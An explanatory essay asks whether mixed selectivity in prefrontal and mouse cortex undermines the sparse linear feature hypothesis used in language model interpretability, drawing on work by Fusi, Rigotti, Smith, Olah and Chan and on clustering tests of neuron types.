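The fully mixed code has drawbacks. With six features of ten values each, a pure code needs 60 neurons and a fully mixed one needs a million. When Johnston and colleagues include the energy needed to keep idle neurons alive, pure codes do better when little energy is available. A fully mixed code also makes large errors as often as small ones. For example, it is as likely to mistake a line at 90 degrees for one at 180 degrees as for one at 100. Codes with less mixing therefore do better when the size of the error matters and energy is scarce.

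Johnston and colleagues also report mixed selectivity in recordings where it did not enable any linear decoding useful for the animal's behaviour, which flexibility alone would not explain. Flexibility and robustness to noise are compatible explanations, since the same interaction terms provide both benefits, but the second transfers poorly to artificial networks. Spike counts vary from trial to trial, while a language model's activations on a given input are essentially the same every time. To the extent that the cortex mixes variables to cope with this variability, its mixing is weak evidence that a language model needs to do the same.

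### From mixed neurons to no short list of parts

The argument depends most on the premise that a mixed population has no short list of meaningful parts, and this premise has the least direct support. Fusi and colleagues write that the activity of a single mixed neuron "doesn't mean anything by itself" and that what it encodes is clear only in light of the other neurons. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* (2022) describes neurons that mix variables with weights that vary from cell to cell, so the cells don't fall into categories.

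These claims are about neurons, but the sparse linear hypothesis is about directions in activation space, and it could be true even if no neuron meant anything on its own. To argue against it, one would have to show that the directions are meaningless too, or that there are far too many of them. None of these neuroscientists argues for either conclusion, but their work suggests two ways to make the case.

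With k binary variables, the population's response is an average plus one term for every set of one or more variables, which makes 2^k − 1 terms. Ten variables give 1,023 terms, of which 10 are the separate effects of single variables, 45 involve pairs, 120 involve triples, and 638 involve five or more variables. If each variable is +1 or −1, the term for five variables depends on their product, which is +1 when an even number of them are −1. A person could define a feature this way, but hardly anyone would recognise it as a concept from examples. If a population has strong interactions of every order, most of its terms are like this.

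The second way uses the geometry of the fully mixed code, in which all conditions are equally far apart, whether they differ in one variable or in all of them. Four binary variables, for example, make 16 conditions. There are 6,435 ways to split these into two groups of eight, and four of the splits correspond to the variables. Because the conditions are equally far apart, a linear readout can make every split equally well, so someone who saw only the activity could not tell which four splits were the variables.

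Looking at single neurons wouldn't necessarily help, because, as Johnston and colleagues point out, the distances between conditions stay the same if one rotates the code so that almost every neuron changes its firing in every condition. But the cortex need not be this extreme. A population can have the maximum number of dimensions and still place two conditions closer together when they share a fruit or a rule. The high dimensionality that the researchers measured in 2013 therefore doesn't show that the geometry has stopped reflecting the variables.

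Even the fully mixed code has one list of meaningful parts, with a separate direction for each condition. A condition such as "banana on the breath, strawberry on the ground" is easy enough to understand, but the list is too long. Ten binary variables have only 20 values but make 1,024 conditions. Smith warns about such lists in his essay on the strong feature hypothesis, where he imagines a model that stores three colours and three shapes separately. A sparse autoencoder with too many directions could learn nine features, one for each coloured shape, instead of the six that the model uses. Smith compares this to a character in a Jorge Luis Borges story who gives every number its own name and cannot see why the result isn't a number system.

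In Smith's example, the sparse autoencoder describes the model incorrectly. In a fully mixed population, the longer list would be correct but would do little more than restate which conditions exist. The premise would therefore be false without the word "short".

In the interpretability literature, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* comes closest to this premise. It lists ways for neurons to respond to several unrelated things without superposition. In one, a network stores its input as something like a dense binary code, which no reasonable number of features would describe. This might happen when a network memorises large amounts of data that lack any pattern. But the essay says that the known mathematical constructions of this kind are probably too contrived for training to produce, and that it has no concrete demonstration of neurons in a real model responding to unrelated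 things without superposition.

### How much a brain can mix

The same exponential growth prevents a brain from mixing every variable with every other. Tye and colleagues think it doesn't need to, because the world is structured. An animal may have to combine some variables in one task and others in another, but rarely has to combine variables across tasks.

If 20 variables divide into two tasks with ten variables each, mixing only within each task takes 2^10 + 2^10 = 2,048 neurons, compared with 2^20 = 1,048,576 for mixing all 20. With four tasks of five variables each, it takes 4 × 2^5 = 128.

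The brain then needs some way to select the variables that matter at the moment, which Tye and colleagues call gating. Suitable connections between neurons could do this, but they are sometimes hard to learn, so Tye and colleagues propose two other mechanisms that could help. One is oscillations, rhythmic changes in the excitability of millions of neurons that could draw a cell into different groups at different moments. The other is neuromodulators, chemicals that change how strongly neurons respond. Because neurons carry different receptors, a given neuromodulator would amplify some groups of cells and not others.

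Gating weakens the premise about short lists. If a brain mixes variables only within tasks, we can at least divide its activity by task, and a task with five binary variables has 32 conditions rather than a million. The gates must also receive a signal identifying the current task, and this signal is presumably available separately from the mixture it controls. The challenge would then apply within each task, where the variables still interact in every possible way, but not to the brain as a whole.

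### The step to artificial networks

Some of the same neuroscientists make the comparison with artificial networks themselves. Tye and colleagues observe that the units of these networks have always added up many inputs and applied a nonlinear function to the sum, which makes mixed selectivity almost unavoidable whenever the inputs carry different signals. They trace the idea back to the perceptron, an early learning machine by Frank Rosenblatt. Its original version had an intermediate layer of units with random connections to the input, and a linear readout could not have separated the classes without this layer's mixing. Fusi and colleagues likewise describe expanding dimensionality as one of the fundamental operations of deep networks.

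But both groups qualify the comparison. Fusi and colleagues add that successful deep networks balance expanding dimensionality with reducing it, which discards differences that should not affect the output. According to Tye and colleagues, near-maximal dimensionality is most useful when a population of neurons lacks information about which task it will serve, perhaps because the neurons don't receive individually tailored error signals. Backpropagation, the standard method for training artificial networks, provides such signals, so a network trained this way on one task may need only a few specific combinations, even if the task is complex. A language model has to handle many tasks, so experiments on trained networks are needed to determine whether it faces the same demands as the brain.

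Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from mixed selectivity. They observe that many neurons in deep networks have it and take this as support for the idea that features are in superposition. By "mixed selectivity" they mean that a neuron represents several unrelated features, which doesn't require an interaction term. They also looked for meaningful directions in brain recordings and found evidence that superposition may occur there too. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes that sparse coding can recover understandable features from both biological and artificial networks.

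Two steps of the challenge therefore don't appear in any of these papers. The first is the claim that strong interaction terms leave a population without a short list of meaningful directions, as opposed to meaningful neurons. The second is the inference from prefrontal recordings that artificial networks will lack such a list.

### Smith's case against the strong feature hypothesis

Smith reaches a similar conclusion about artificial networks without relying on mixed selectivity. His essay mentions the brain only to ask whether we would expect every feature in a human mind, or even in an insect's, to map onto a simple concept, and if not, why we should expect it of an AI model. The prefrontal recordings could help to answer his question.

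Smith doubts that "simple concept" is a clear idea. "Dog" could be simple or a compound of the different breeds, and if a network could represent both "dog" and "greyhound", it is unclear which would be simpler. He also argues that the meaning of a direction depends on how the rest of the network uses it. When he studied how small language models handle relative clauses, he found directions that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural. But many of these directions appeared to have a narrower role when judged by the inputs that activated them most strongly. Someone who labelled them from those inputs alone would have missed what they did in the sentences Smith was studying.

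*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) finds a similar problem in how researchers use the word "monosemantic". Some call a unit monosemantic if it fires on a coherent set of inputs, others if a short description covers its behaviour, and others if it plays a single causal role in the computation. A unit can pass one test and fail another.

Smith's other main argument is about what a network has to represent at all. He takes it from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explicit from tacit representation. A system represents something explicitly if some part of it stands for that thing, as a spreadsheet cell stands for a price, and tacitly if it behaves in the right way without any such part.

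Chess shows why some knowledge has to be tacit. Suppose a player chooses a move by consulting a mental picture of the board. This explains little, because they still have to choose a move using the picture. If they do that by consulting another explicit representation, the same problem recurs. The explanation eventually has to end in processes that produce the right move without consulting another representation.

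The chess program AlphaZero, for example, may prefer one move to another because it searched far ahead and the positions that followed the preferred move were better on average. Parts of the program represent how good a position is, but the reason for preferring the move may not be represented in anything smaller than the whole search. Someone who listed every feature of such a system to check whether it was safe could miss a plan or goal that the system never represents explicitly.

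Smith's objection is different from the one based on prefrontal mixing, and a network could have either problem without the other. In one respect, the two objections are opposed. Fusi and colleagues call information explicit when downstream cells can easily access it. Interaction terms make combinations explicit in this sense, and a linear readout of the neurons in the 2013 study could make practically any yes/no decision about the conditions. Smith, by contrast, is concerned with knowledge that may not be available in any one place.

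In a later review of his essay, Smith wrote that he should have been a bit more confident and that "the strong feature hypothesis is wrong" would have been a better title. He now thinks the regress was probably always fatal to any version that includes monosemanticity. If a model recognises Arabic by activating an Arabic feature, we still need to know how that feature recognises Arabic. A version that keeps the linear directions without requiring people to understand them seems more defensible to him, though he is sceptical of that too.

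Smith also thinks researchers have moved away from the strong hypothesis since he wrote the essay, though probably mostly for other reasons. He considers sparse autoencoders more useful as approximate tools for exploring a model than for finding its true variables. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) takes up his distinction. To explain why sparse autoencoders fail to reconstruct some of a model's activity, it adopts the weak hypothesis and treats each activation as a sparse sum of linear features plus a dense remainder. That remainder could be noise, nonlinear features or anything else that doesn't fit into a few linear dimensions.

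## The reply that mixed neurons are compatible with linear features

The sparse linear hypothesis is about directions in activation space, not single neurons, so a defender can accept everything the prefrontal recordings show and still expect activity to be a sum of meaningful directions. This compatibility is easy to show for linear mixing. It also holds for interaction terms, but with a drawback.

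### Rotating the axes

Suppose that one neuron follows the scent in the mouse example and another follows the fruit, with rates of 10 + 5a and 10 + 5b spikes per second. As before, a and b are +1 for strawberry and −1 for banana. Now replace this pair with two others:

neuron 1 = 10 + 4a + 3b

neuron 2 = 10 − 3a + 4b

| Scent | Fruit | Scent neuron | Fruit neuron | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
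| banana | banana | 5 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| banana | strawberry | 5 | 15 | 9 | 17 |
| strawberry | banana | 15 | 5 | 11 | 3 |
| strawberry | strawberry | 15 | 15 | 17 | 11 |

Both new neurons respond to scent and fruit, so someone who recorded only one would struggle to say what it represents. But the pair still represents each feature along its own direction. Changing the scent from banana to strawberry moves the pair of rates by (8, −6), and changing the fruit moves it by (6, 8). These directions are at right angles and each step has length 10, as in the original pair. A linear readout that subtracts the baseline of 10 from each rate and applies the weights 4 and −3 gives 25a, which doesn't depend on the fruit. The weights 3 and 4 give 25b. The second pair is the first with its axes rotated, and the same can happen with a thousand neurons and a thousand features.

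Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, calls this a trivial way to spread a representation over many neurons, because it leaves the geometry unchanged. In some parts of a language model, the axes are arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues point out that you could apply a random invertible linear transformation to a model's word embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for words) and undo it in the weights that follow. The model would behave identically, although each number in the list would mean something else.

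This freedom disappears when each neuron applies its own nonlinear function, such as a threshold, to its input. That makes the directions of individual neurons special, and features may tend to line up with them. Cortical neurons have thresholds too, so the rotation argument shows that their mixing is compatible with linear features but doesn't explain why they mix.

Lawrence Chan, who wrote the 2024 essay on superposition and polysemanticity, offers a partial explanation. If features rarely occur together, a network gains little by giving each its own neuron, and other influences on training may matter more. Chan trained small networks that were wide enough to solve their tasks perfectly with one feature per neuron, but they often developed mixed neurons instead. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) likewise lists accidents of training among the causes of polysemantic neurons.

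But rotation can't explain interaction terms because, like all linear mixing, it adds no dimensions. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* reports that neuroscientists have found little purely linear mixing in recordings. The rotation argument therefore answers a version of the challenge that few neuroscientists would make.

### Two exact dictionaries for the same recordings

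In the formula for the mouse example, r = w1·a + w2·b + w3·ab, the interaction can be treated as another feature. The list w3 is a direction, like w1 and w2, and its coefficient, ab, indicates whether scent and fruit match. This coefficient is a nonlinear function of a and b, but the hypothesis allows features to be nonlinear functions of the input. As Elhage and colleagues remark, whether a representation is linear depends on what one counts as a feature.

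The same approach works for the experiment analysed in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti, Barak and colleagues, 2013). The experiment had 24 conditions, each combining a first object, a different second object and a task. We want a dictionary, a set of directions (often called atoms) whose weighted sums reproduce the population's average response to every condition.

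The simplest dictionary has one atom per condition:

response = x_1·W_1 + x_2·W_2 + … + x_24·W_24

Let W_k be the average response to condition k, and let x_k be 1 in that condition and 0 in all others. The sum then has exactly one nonzero term, the average response to the current condition, so the code is as sparse as possible.

The other dictionary uses separate effects and interactions. To write it down, give each object two arbitrary labels, p and q, which are +1 and +1 for object A, +1 and −1 for B, −1 and +1 for C, and −1 and −1 for D. The three numbers p, q and pq then capture any difference between the objects. Now build up the coefficients:

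- The overall average has a coefficient that is always 1. The first object contributes three numbers and the second object three more, which makes seven coefficients.
- Multiplying a number for the first object by a number for the second gives nine possible products. Only five of these add anything new, because the two objects are always different. (For instance, p1p2 + q1q2 + p1q1p2q2 is always −1, so any two of these products determine the third.) This brings the total to 12.
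- Let t be +1 for recall and −1 for recognition. Multiplying each of the 12 coefficients by t gives 12 more, so there are 24 in all.

Eight of the 24 coefficients represent the average and the separate effects of the two objects and the task, and the other 16 represent interactions. Each neuron has 24 average rates and 24 unknown weights, and the coefficients are independent, so exactly one set of weights solves the equations. This dictionary therefore also reproduces every average response perfectly. But each coefficient is either +1 or −1 in every condition, so all 24 atoms are always active.

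Both dictionaries are linear, and both would reproduce the neurons' responses exactly, whatever those responses were. High dimensionality cannot by itself refute sparse linear coding, because any finite set of conditions can be represented by a dictionary with one active atom per condition. Some neuroscientists even describe mixed codes as sparse. According to Johnston and colleagues, earlier work showed that coding for conjunctions of features produces a "neatly packaged and sparse representation" that suits linear decoders.

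### What the dictionaries cost

The first dictionary is only a list of the conditions. It has an atom for "C, then A, in recall" and another for "C, then A, in recognition", but it doesn't show that these conditions share two objects. The second dictionary does show what the conditions have in common, but it isn't sparse, and many of its atoms mean nothing to a person. For example, a product such as t·p1·q2 depends on labels we made up.

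*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives a useful standard. In a network that makes good use of superposition, the active features are far fewer than the neurons, the neurons are far fewer than the features, and the features are far fewer than the possible patterns of active features. The last condition makes a dictionary useful because a modest number of features can then describe an enormous number of situations. In the first dictionary, at most one of the 24 atoms is active, so there are only 25 patterns, including the one with nothing active. In the second, all the atoms are always active, so there is only one pattern. Neither dictionary needs superposition, because there are 237 recorded neurons and only 24 atoms.

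The high dimensionality does rule out some dictionaries that are both short and meaningful. One has ten atoms, with one for each object in first place, one for each object in second place and one for each task. Three are active at a time. Another lets the code for an object depend on the task, with atoms such as "C first, in recognition". It has 16 atoms, of which two are active at a time.

| Dictionary | Atoms | Active at once | Maximum dimensions |
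|---|---|---|---|
| One atom per condition | 24 | 1 | 24 |
| Separate effects and all interactions | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Objects in each position, plus tasks | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Objects in each position and task | 16 | 2 | 14 |

The ten-atom dictionary has no interactions, so, as we saw, it allows at most 4.7 per cent of the 16.8 million yes/no classifications of the conditions. The 16-atom dictionary allows more, because each of its atoms belongs to only one task and a readout's weights can therefore be set separately for each task. Within one task, a noiseless code of this kind allows 1,862 of the 4,096 classifications of the 12 object sequences. Squaring this gives 3,467,044 classifications for both tasks together, which is 20.7 per cent of the total and corresponds to an estimated dimensionality of 21.7. The researchers' estimate, which relied partly on resampled neurons, was 24, which is hard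 to explain unless the neurons also combined the two objects with each other.

So the recordings are evidence against particular short dictionaries, including those an experimenter would probably try first. A defender of the hypothesis can always add atoms for the missing combinations, but each addition brings the dictionary closer to a list of the experimental conditions.

### Coloured shapes

Smith's coloured shapes pose the opposite problem, because the smaller dictionary is correct. It has six atoms, two of them active at a time, so the response to a red circle is the sum of the red and circle directions. But the nine-atom dictionary fits equally well with only one atom active at a time.

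The usual training methods for sparse autoencoders favour the wrong dictionary. Suppose that the six directions all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. To reconstruct a red circle, the six-atom dictionary needs two coefficients of 1, which add up to 2. The nine-atom dictionary needs only one coefficient of √2, about 1.41, because it has an atom pointing halfway between red and circle. Many sparse autoencoders are trained with a penalty proportional to the sum of the coefficients, and others limit the number of active atoms. Both methods favour the nine-atom dictionary of coloured shapes.

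*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* tested this with synthetic data, including examples that paired one of five colours with one of three shapes. The autoencoders learned combinations instead of the individual features that the experimenters meant to build in. But the first dataset was flawed: Chan pointed out in a comment that its best directions really were combinations, and an author who replied agreed that the data did not have the intended features.

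When there are many variables, there are too many combinations for an autoencoder to learn an atom for each, even if the penalty favours doing so. But it might still learn atoms for the most common combinations, so a dictionary that looks sparse and understandable may not match the parts that the network uses.

Olah uses coloured shapes to separate two ideas that people often run together under the name "distributed representation". One is composition, in which a network describes an object by combining independent features such as "red" and "circle". The other is superposition. The examples come from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe, who compared several ways for neurons to represent coloured shapes. With five colours and three shapes, they work out as follows:

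- A local code has one neuron for each of the 15 coloured shapes. A linear readout can select any set of them, for example black circles and white triangles but not black triangles or white circles.
- A compositional code has eight neurons, one for each colour and one for each shape, and two of them are active at a time. It cannot support the selection just described, which is XOR again.
- A dense code gives each coloured shape its own pattern across four neurons, since four on/off neurons have 16 possible patterns. It is the most compact of the three, but a linear readout of it cannot select most colours or shapes.

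Composition and superposition trade off because both draw on the same limited set of activation patterns. A group of m on/off neurons has 2^m possible patterns. If features combine freely, every combination needs its own pattern, so only m features fit. If they never combine, up to 2^m fit, although recovering them requires a nonlinear step. Networks can do some of both when features are sparse, because most combinations are then rare, which leaves patterns free to represent other features.

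In these terms, the high-dimensional prefrontal code resembles the local code. If the average responses to 24 conditions are linearly independent, an invertible linear transformation can turn them into 24 separate axes, one per condition. In both codes, this independence lets a linear readout select any set of conditions. The prefrontal code is therefore rich in separate representations of combinations, rather than in superposition or composition.

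This matters for the defence because Olah considers composition critical to understanding neural networks. With composition, the number of parts a person has to understand grows with the number of features rather than the number of their combinations. A dictionary that lists conditions fits the wording of the sparse linear hypothesis, but without the main reason for wanting it to be true.

### Mixed selectivity is not superposition

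The prefrontal results would support the hypothesis if they were an instance of superposition. Klindt and colleagues took mixed neurons as a sign of superposition, but Shi and colleagues distinguish it from mixed selectivity. The proposed advantage of mixed selectivity is higher dimensionality across conditions, whereas superposition concerns how many features can be recovered from a layer of fixed width.

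Nonlinear mixing and superposition have opposite effects. In the mouse example, nonlinear mixing expands two variables into three dimensions. In the smallest example of superposition, a network represents two features in one dimension. An interaction term makes a combination of variables easier to read, whereas overlap between feature directions makes each feature harder to read.

Another difference, Shi and colleagues note, is that models of neural populations usually give every task variable a value on every trial, while models of superposition assume that most features are absent most of the time. Recoding a variable can make it sparser. In Chan's example of books in a library, "language" has a value for every book, but "is in Hindi" is false for most of them. Recoding the variables in the monkeys' experiment this way gives the ten-atom dictionary, which describes the separate effects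 but misses the interactions.

Mixed-looking neurons can also appear without superposition when a network computes an interaction. Chan's example is a network that has to multiply two numbers, x and y. A natural solution uses the identity

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

Some neurons respond to the sum x + y and others to the difference x − y. Each group approximates one of the squares, and the next layer subtracts the results. A researcher who examined one neuron at a time might wonder why it fires when either x or y is large. But the network doesn't need superposition, because the input has only two dimensions. Chan acknowledges that one could call x + y and x − y the natural features here, and say that the neurons look confusing only to someone who expects x and y.

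The example is useful here because the product xy is an interaction term. A network can compute it from a few simple parts, but those parts are steps in a calculation, and it is hard to see what they are for without knowing the whole calculation.

Chan thinks superposition probably causes a substantial fraction of the polysemantic neurons in real models, because multiplication and rotation do not explain neurons that respond to completely unrelated things. Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

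### When mixing hides the separate stimuli

The defence so far assumes that features remain easy to recover after neurons mix them. Orhan and Ma (2014), in *Neural Population Coding of Multiple Stimuli*, studied when this is true. In their main model, a population of neurons responds to two stimuli at once, such as the directions in which two patterns move. Each neuron's average response is a weighted average of its responses to each stimulus alone. One group of neurons gives more weight to the first stimulus and the other to the second.

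A simplified version with two neurons shows what goes wrong:

r1 = w·s1 + (1 − w)·s2 + noise

r2 = (1 − w)·s1 + w·s2 + noise

Here s1 and s2 are the stimuli, and w lies between 0.5 and 1. Adding the responses gives s1 + s2, whatever the value of w. But their difference is (2w − 1)(s1 − s2), which shrinks as the mixing becomes stronger. To recover s1 separately from s2, a decoder has to magnify this difference, and it magnifies the noise too. If the noise in the two neurons is independent, the variance of the estimate of s1 is

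σ²/2 × (1 + 1/(2w − 1)²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise. Without mixing (w = 1), this is σ². It rises to 1.9σ² at w = 0.8 and 13σ² at w = 0.6. At w = 0.5, both neurons report the same average and no decoder can separate the stimuli.

In the full model, Orhan and Ma found that mixing could reduce accuracy by several orders of magnitude when the two stimuli were similar. Going from no mixing to equal weights lowered accuracy more than either halving the strength of the neurons' responses or doubling the variance of their noise. The loss grew with the number of stimuli and shrank when the weights varied more between neurons.

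Mixing did no harm in the rotation argument because the rotation used a negative weight. Neuron 2 in the earlier table fires less for a strawberry scent, which puts the two feature directions at right angles. In Orhan and Ma's main model, all weights are positive, so mixing pushes the two directions closer together. When they allowed negative weights and assumed independent noise, two neurons did best when they responded along perpendicular directions, however the pair was oriented. Random mixing with both positive and negative weights also did very well, especially in large populations.

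The amount of mixing in single neurons is therefore a poor guide to how well a population preserves its features. The overlap between directions matters more. Nonlinearity is also a poor guide, since one nonlinear averaging rule that Orhan and Ma tested was about as harmful as the linear one, while another was much less harmful.

A linear readout can recover a feature exactly even when feature directions overlap. Garg and colleagues distinguish the direction that represents a feature from the direction a readout uses to detect it. The directions for "cat" and "happy" may overlap, but a readout can still detect "cat" perfectly if its direction is at right angles to the one for "happy". The weights for s1 in the two-neuron model work this way, and their only drawback is that they magnify noise. As with the earlier argument about noise, this magnification matters more for a brain than for a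 language model. But in superposition, where there are more features than dimensions, a readout direction can't be at right angles to the directions of all the other features, so some interference remains even without noise.

Orhan and Ma also suggest that mixing may be suitable when the brain needs some function of the stimuli rather than the stimuli themselves. If it needs only their average, neurons that compute the average are ideal. The prefrontal case may be similar, since the monkeys ultimately needed to respond correctly to a combination. But someone looking for a sparse list of meaningful features wants to recover the parts of the combination, and a population well suited to producing the response may not be suited to that.

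### Evidence that could separate the two views

Both exact dictionaries fit all 24 conditions, so fitting the data cannot tell us whether either is right. Predicting a condition that was left out can. Suppose that we fit a compositional dictionary to eight of the nine coloured shapes and leave out the blue square. The dictionary predicts its response from the others:

blue square = blue circle + red square − red circle

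A dictionary with one atom per coloured shape makes no prediction about a coloured shape missing from the data, because it has no atom for it. The dictionary of separate effects and all interactions makes no prediction either, because it has 24 unknown weights per neuron and only 23 conditions to fit them, so it can accommodate any response to the missing condition. Only a dictionary that leaves something out, such as the 10-atom or 16-atom one, makes predictions about new combinations that could fail, so only such a dictionary can gain support from correct predictions.

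Neuroscientists test a related property, cross-condition generalisation, which is the accuracy of a readout trained on some conditions and tested on others. If a code had a separate, perpendicular axis for every coloured shape, a readout trained to detect "red" on circles and triangles would be at chance on squares, whereas in a compositional code it would still work. But a population could have large separate effects of colour and shape along with small, reliable interactions, and so might generalise well and still have the maximum dimensionality. A successful test would therefore support reusable directions without showing that they account for all of the population's activity.

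It would also help to measure how sparse the features are on natural inputs. The monkeys' experiment is a poor test of sparsity, because the task and both objects had a value on every trial and the design included all their combinations. In ordinary life or text, most things are absent most of the time. One could fit dictionaries to increasingly varied inputs and see how many atoms they need for the same accuracy. Adding a sixth colour to inputs with three shapes takes one new atom if the network composes colours and shapes, but three if it stores every combination separately. If the number of atoms kept growing with the number of combinations, the sparse description would mostly list what the network has encountered.

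The most direct evidence would come from interventions, which change a feature and measure the effect on the network's behaviour. Reading a feature from the activity is not enough because, as Olah points out, a linear readout can detect "red" in the local code, which has no "red" feature. Shi and colleagues rank claims about features by strength, with a successful readout near the bottom and claims that require interventions near the top.

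Suppose, for example, we subtract the average response to red shapes from the average response to blue shapes, and add the difference to the response to a red circle. If the code is compositional, the result is exactly the response to a blue circle, and adding the same difference to the response to a red square gives the response to a blue square. If each of nine coloured shapes has its own perpendicular axis, adding the difference subtracts a third of the response to each red shape and adds a third of the response to each blue one. The result is two-thirds of the response to a red circle, a third of the response to each blue shape, and negative amounts of the responses to the red triangle and red square. This combination doesn't match the response to any coloured shape, and its largest component is still the response to the red circle.

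Interventions could also test what the interactions do. In an artificial network, a researcher can compute the interaction terms for a chosen set of inputs and remove them from the activations while leaving the separate effects in place. If the network then fails only on decisions that depend on combinations, it was using the interactions to make those decisions, as the theory of mixed selectivity proposes. If a few meaningful directions are enough to restore its performance, the sparse linear view can also account for the interactions' role.

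## Whether neurons mix variables at random or fall into types

The argument against sparse linear features relies on the idea that each prefrontal neuron responds to a different combination of variables. But the neurons could instead fall into a few types, with all neurons of one type responding alike. A list of the types would then describe the population, even if each type combined several variables. The dimensionality measured in 2013 doesn't settle whether prefrontal neurons fall into types, because 24 types of neuron can produce 24 dimensions just as well as neurons with no types.

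### Neurons as points in a cloud

To measure dimensionality, researchers plot each condition as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. To look for types, they instead plot each neuron as a point in a space whose axes are its sensitivities to the variables. In the mouse example, the axes are scent, fruit and their interaction, so the fruit neuron is at (0, 5, 0), the sum neuron at (3, 5, 0) and the conjunction neuron at (3, 3, 3). If several hundred neurons plotted this way form separate clumps, the population is categorical, and if they spread out continuously, it is category-free. The neurons in a clump need not be pure, since a hundred copies of the sum neuron would also be a type.

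Kaufman and colleagues (2022) discuss how this distinction relates to dimensionality in *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries*. Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, adapt a map from them that has clustering on one axis and dimensionality on the other. The mouse example can fill all four corners of such a map:

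| Sensitivities to scent, fruit and interaction | Kind of population | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 neurons at (5, 0, 0) and 100 at (0, 5, 0) | categorical | 2 |
| 200 neurons with random values for scent and fruit, and 0 for the interaction | category-free | 2 |
| 100 neurons each at (5, 0, 0), (0, 5, 0) and (0, 0, 5) | categorical | 3 |
| 300 neurons with random values for all three | category-free | 3 |

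The first two populations are almost interchangeable for a downstream cell. In the first, changing the scent changes the rates of 100 neurons by 10 each, which moves the population a distance of 100. If the random values in the second come from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 3.5, the same change moves the population by about 99. In both, changing the fruit moves the population about as far, at or near right angles to the movement for scent. Someone who saw only the geometry of the four conditions could not tell which population had types.

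### Types in one part of the rat brain and none in another

Early tests of real neurons gave conflicting answers. Raposo, Kaufman and Churchland (2014), in *A category-free neural population supports evolving demands during decision-making*, found no types in the rat posterior parietal cortex, an area towards the back of the brain that contributes to decisions. Hirokawa and colleagues (2019), in *Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables*, did find types in the rat orbitofrontal cortex, a frontal area involved in judging what an outcome is worth. Hocker and colleagues (2021) also reported distinct subpopulations there.

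These findings could all be correct, since the studies covered different brain areas and tasks. The recording method may also matter. Liam Paninski, a statistician and neuroscientist at Columbia University who worked on the mouse study, says in The Transmitter's article *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories* that reports of specialised cells typically come from single electrodes. This approach can miss quieter neurons nearby that respond to a range of things. That would make a population look more orderly than it is, but it can't explain a result that rests on a formal test of all the recorded neurons.

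In monkeys, the best evidence points to something between random mixing and distinct types. The neurons from the 2013 study are more specialised than random wiring would make them. Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues (2017) found that a randomly connected model network resembles the recordings more closely after Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between cells that are active together.

Lindsay and colleagues found that prefrontal neurons in monkeys do not mix variables purely at random, but this does not mean the neurons fall into types. Learning can favour some combinations of variables over others, which stretches or skews the distribution of selectivity across neurons without dividing it into separate clusters.

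### The test on mouse cortex

The largest test so far uses recordings from the International Brain Laboratory, a consortium whose members train mice on the same task. A visual stimulus appears on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turns a wheel to bring it to the centre and earn a drink of water. In some blocks of trials the stimulus appears on the left 80 per cent of the time, and in others it appears mostly on the right, so a mouse can benefit from keeping track of the block.

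Posani and colleagues' preprint covers 13,733 neurons from 43 regions of the cortex. The abstract of a later talk, RISC's *Rarely categorical, highly separable neural representations along the cortical hierarchy* (2026), gives a total of more than 14,000. *Nature* published the study on 15 July 2026, according to ACBS's essay *The Brain as a Network of Meaning*. The figures below come from the preprint.

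The researchers first fitted a regression to predict each neuron's activity in a one-second window around when the stimulus appeared. It used eight variables: the block, the side and contrast of the stimulus, the mouse's choice, the outcome, and the movements of the wheel, the whiskers and the tongue. Each variable has a coefficient for every moment of the trial. Adding up each variable's coefficients over time gives eight sensitivities per neuron, so each neuron can be treated as a point in an eight-dimensional space. On average the regression accounted for 16 per cent of the variance in a neuron's activity, and the researchers left out neurons whose activity it barely helped to predict.

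Then they looked for clumps in each region:

1. A standard procedure called k-means divides the neurons into k groups so that each neuron is close to the centre of its own group. The researchers chose the k that gave the best groups.
2. A silhouette score measures how good the groups are. It compares each neuron's distance from the others in its group with its distance from the nearest neurons outside. The score is close to 1 for tight, well-separated clumps and close to 0 when the groups run into one another.
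3. The researchers generated an artificial cloud from a single multidimensional bell curve, with the same number of neurons, the same averages and the same correlations between sensitivities as the real cloud. This cloud has no clumps by construction. They put it through the first two steps, and repeated this many times.
4. They counted a region as categorical only if its real score was significantly higher than the scores of the artificial clouds, after a correction for the number of regions tested.

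The artificial clouds are essential because k-means finds groups in any data. If neurons in a region differ greatly in how they respond to whisker movements and hardly at all in other ways, their cloud is long and thin. Cutting it in the middle produces two groups that look fairly distinct. In the dorsal part of the anterior cingulate cortex, a prefrontal area, the neurons seemed to form one group whose activity followed whisker movements and another that combined the stimulus side with the choice. But k-means found equally distinct groups in the artificial clouds for this area.

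The researchers tested only regions with at least 50 usable neurons, so the results don't cover all 43 regions. In only three of the tested regions were the neurons more clustered than a random cloud of the same shape: the primary visual cortex, the primary auditory cortex, and the part of the primary touch area that corresponds to the upper limb.

The three exceptions are probably less tidy than the word "categorical" suggests. The researchers describe the clusters there as not well separated. A significant score also shows only that a cloud differs from a single bell curve in a way that improves the groups. Neurons spread evenly around a ring would therefore get a significant score without falling into types. The variables that contributed most to the clusters were the block, the whiskers, the contrast and the choice in the primary visual cortex, and the reward and the whiskers in the auditory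 cortex, so the clusters were not made up of the specialized neurons one might expect. However, the eight variables did not include the orientation or direction of motion of a visual stimulus, to which visual neurons are well known to be selective. The researchers suspect that primary sensory areas take over these groupings from their various inputs, and that later areas mix them.

Anatomists infer a rough hierarchy from the cortex's wiring, with primary sensory areas at the bottom and areas such as the anterior cingulate at the top. Clustering tended to decline toward the top, with a rank correlation of −0.63 between a region's position in the hierarchy and its clustering score relative to the artificial clouds.

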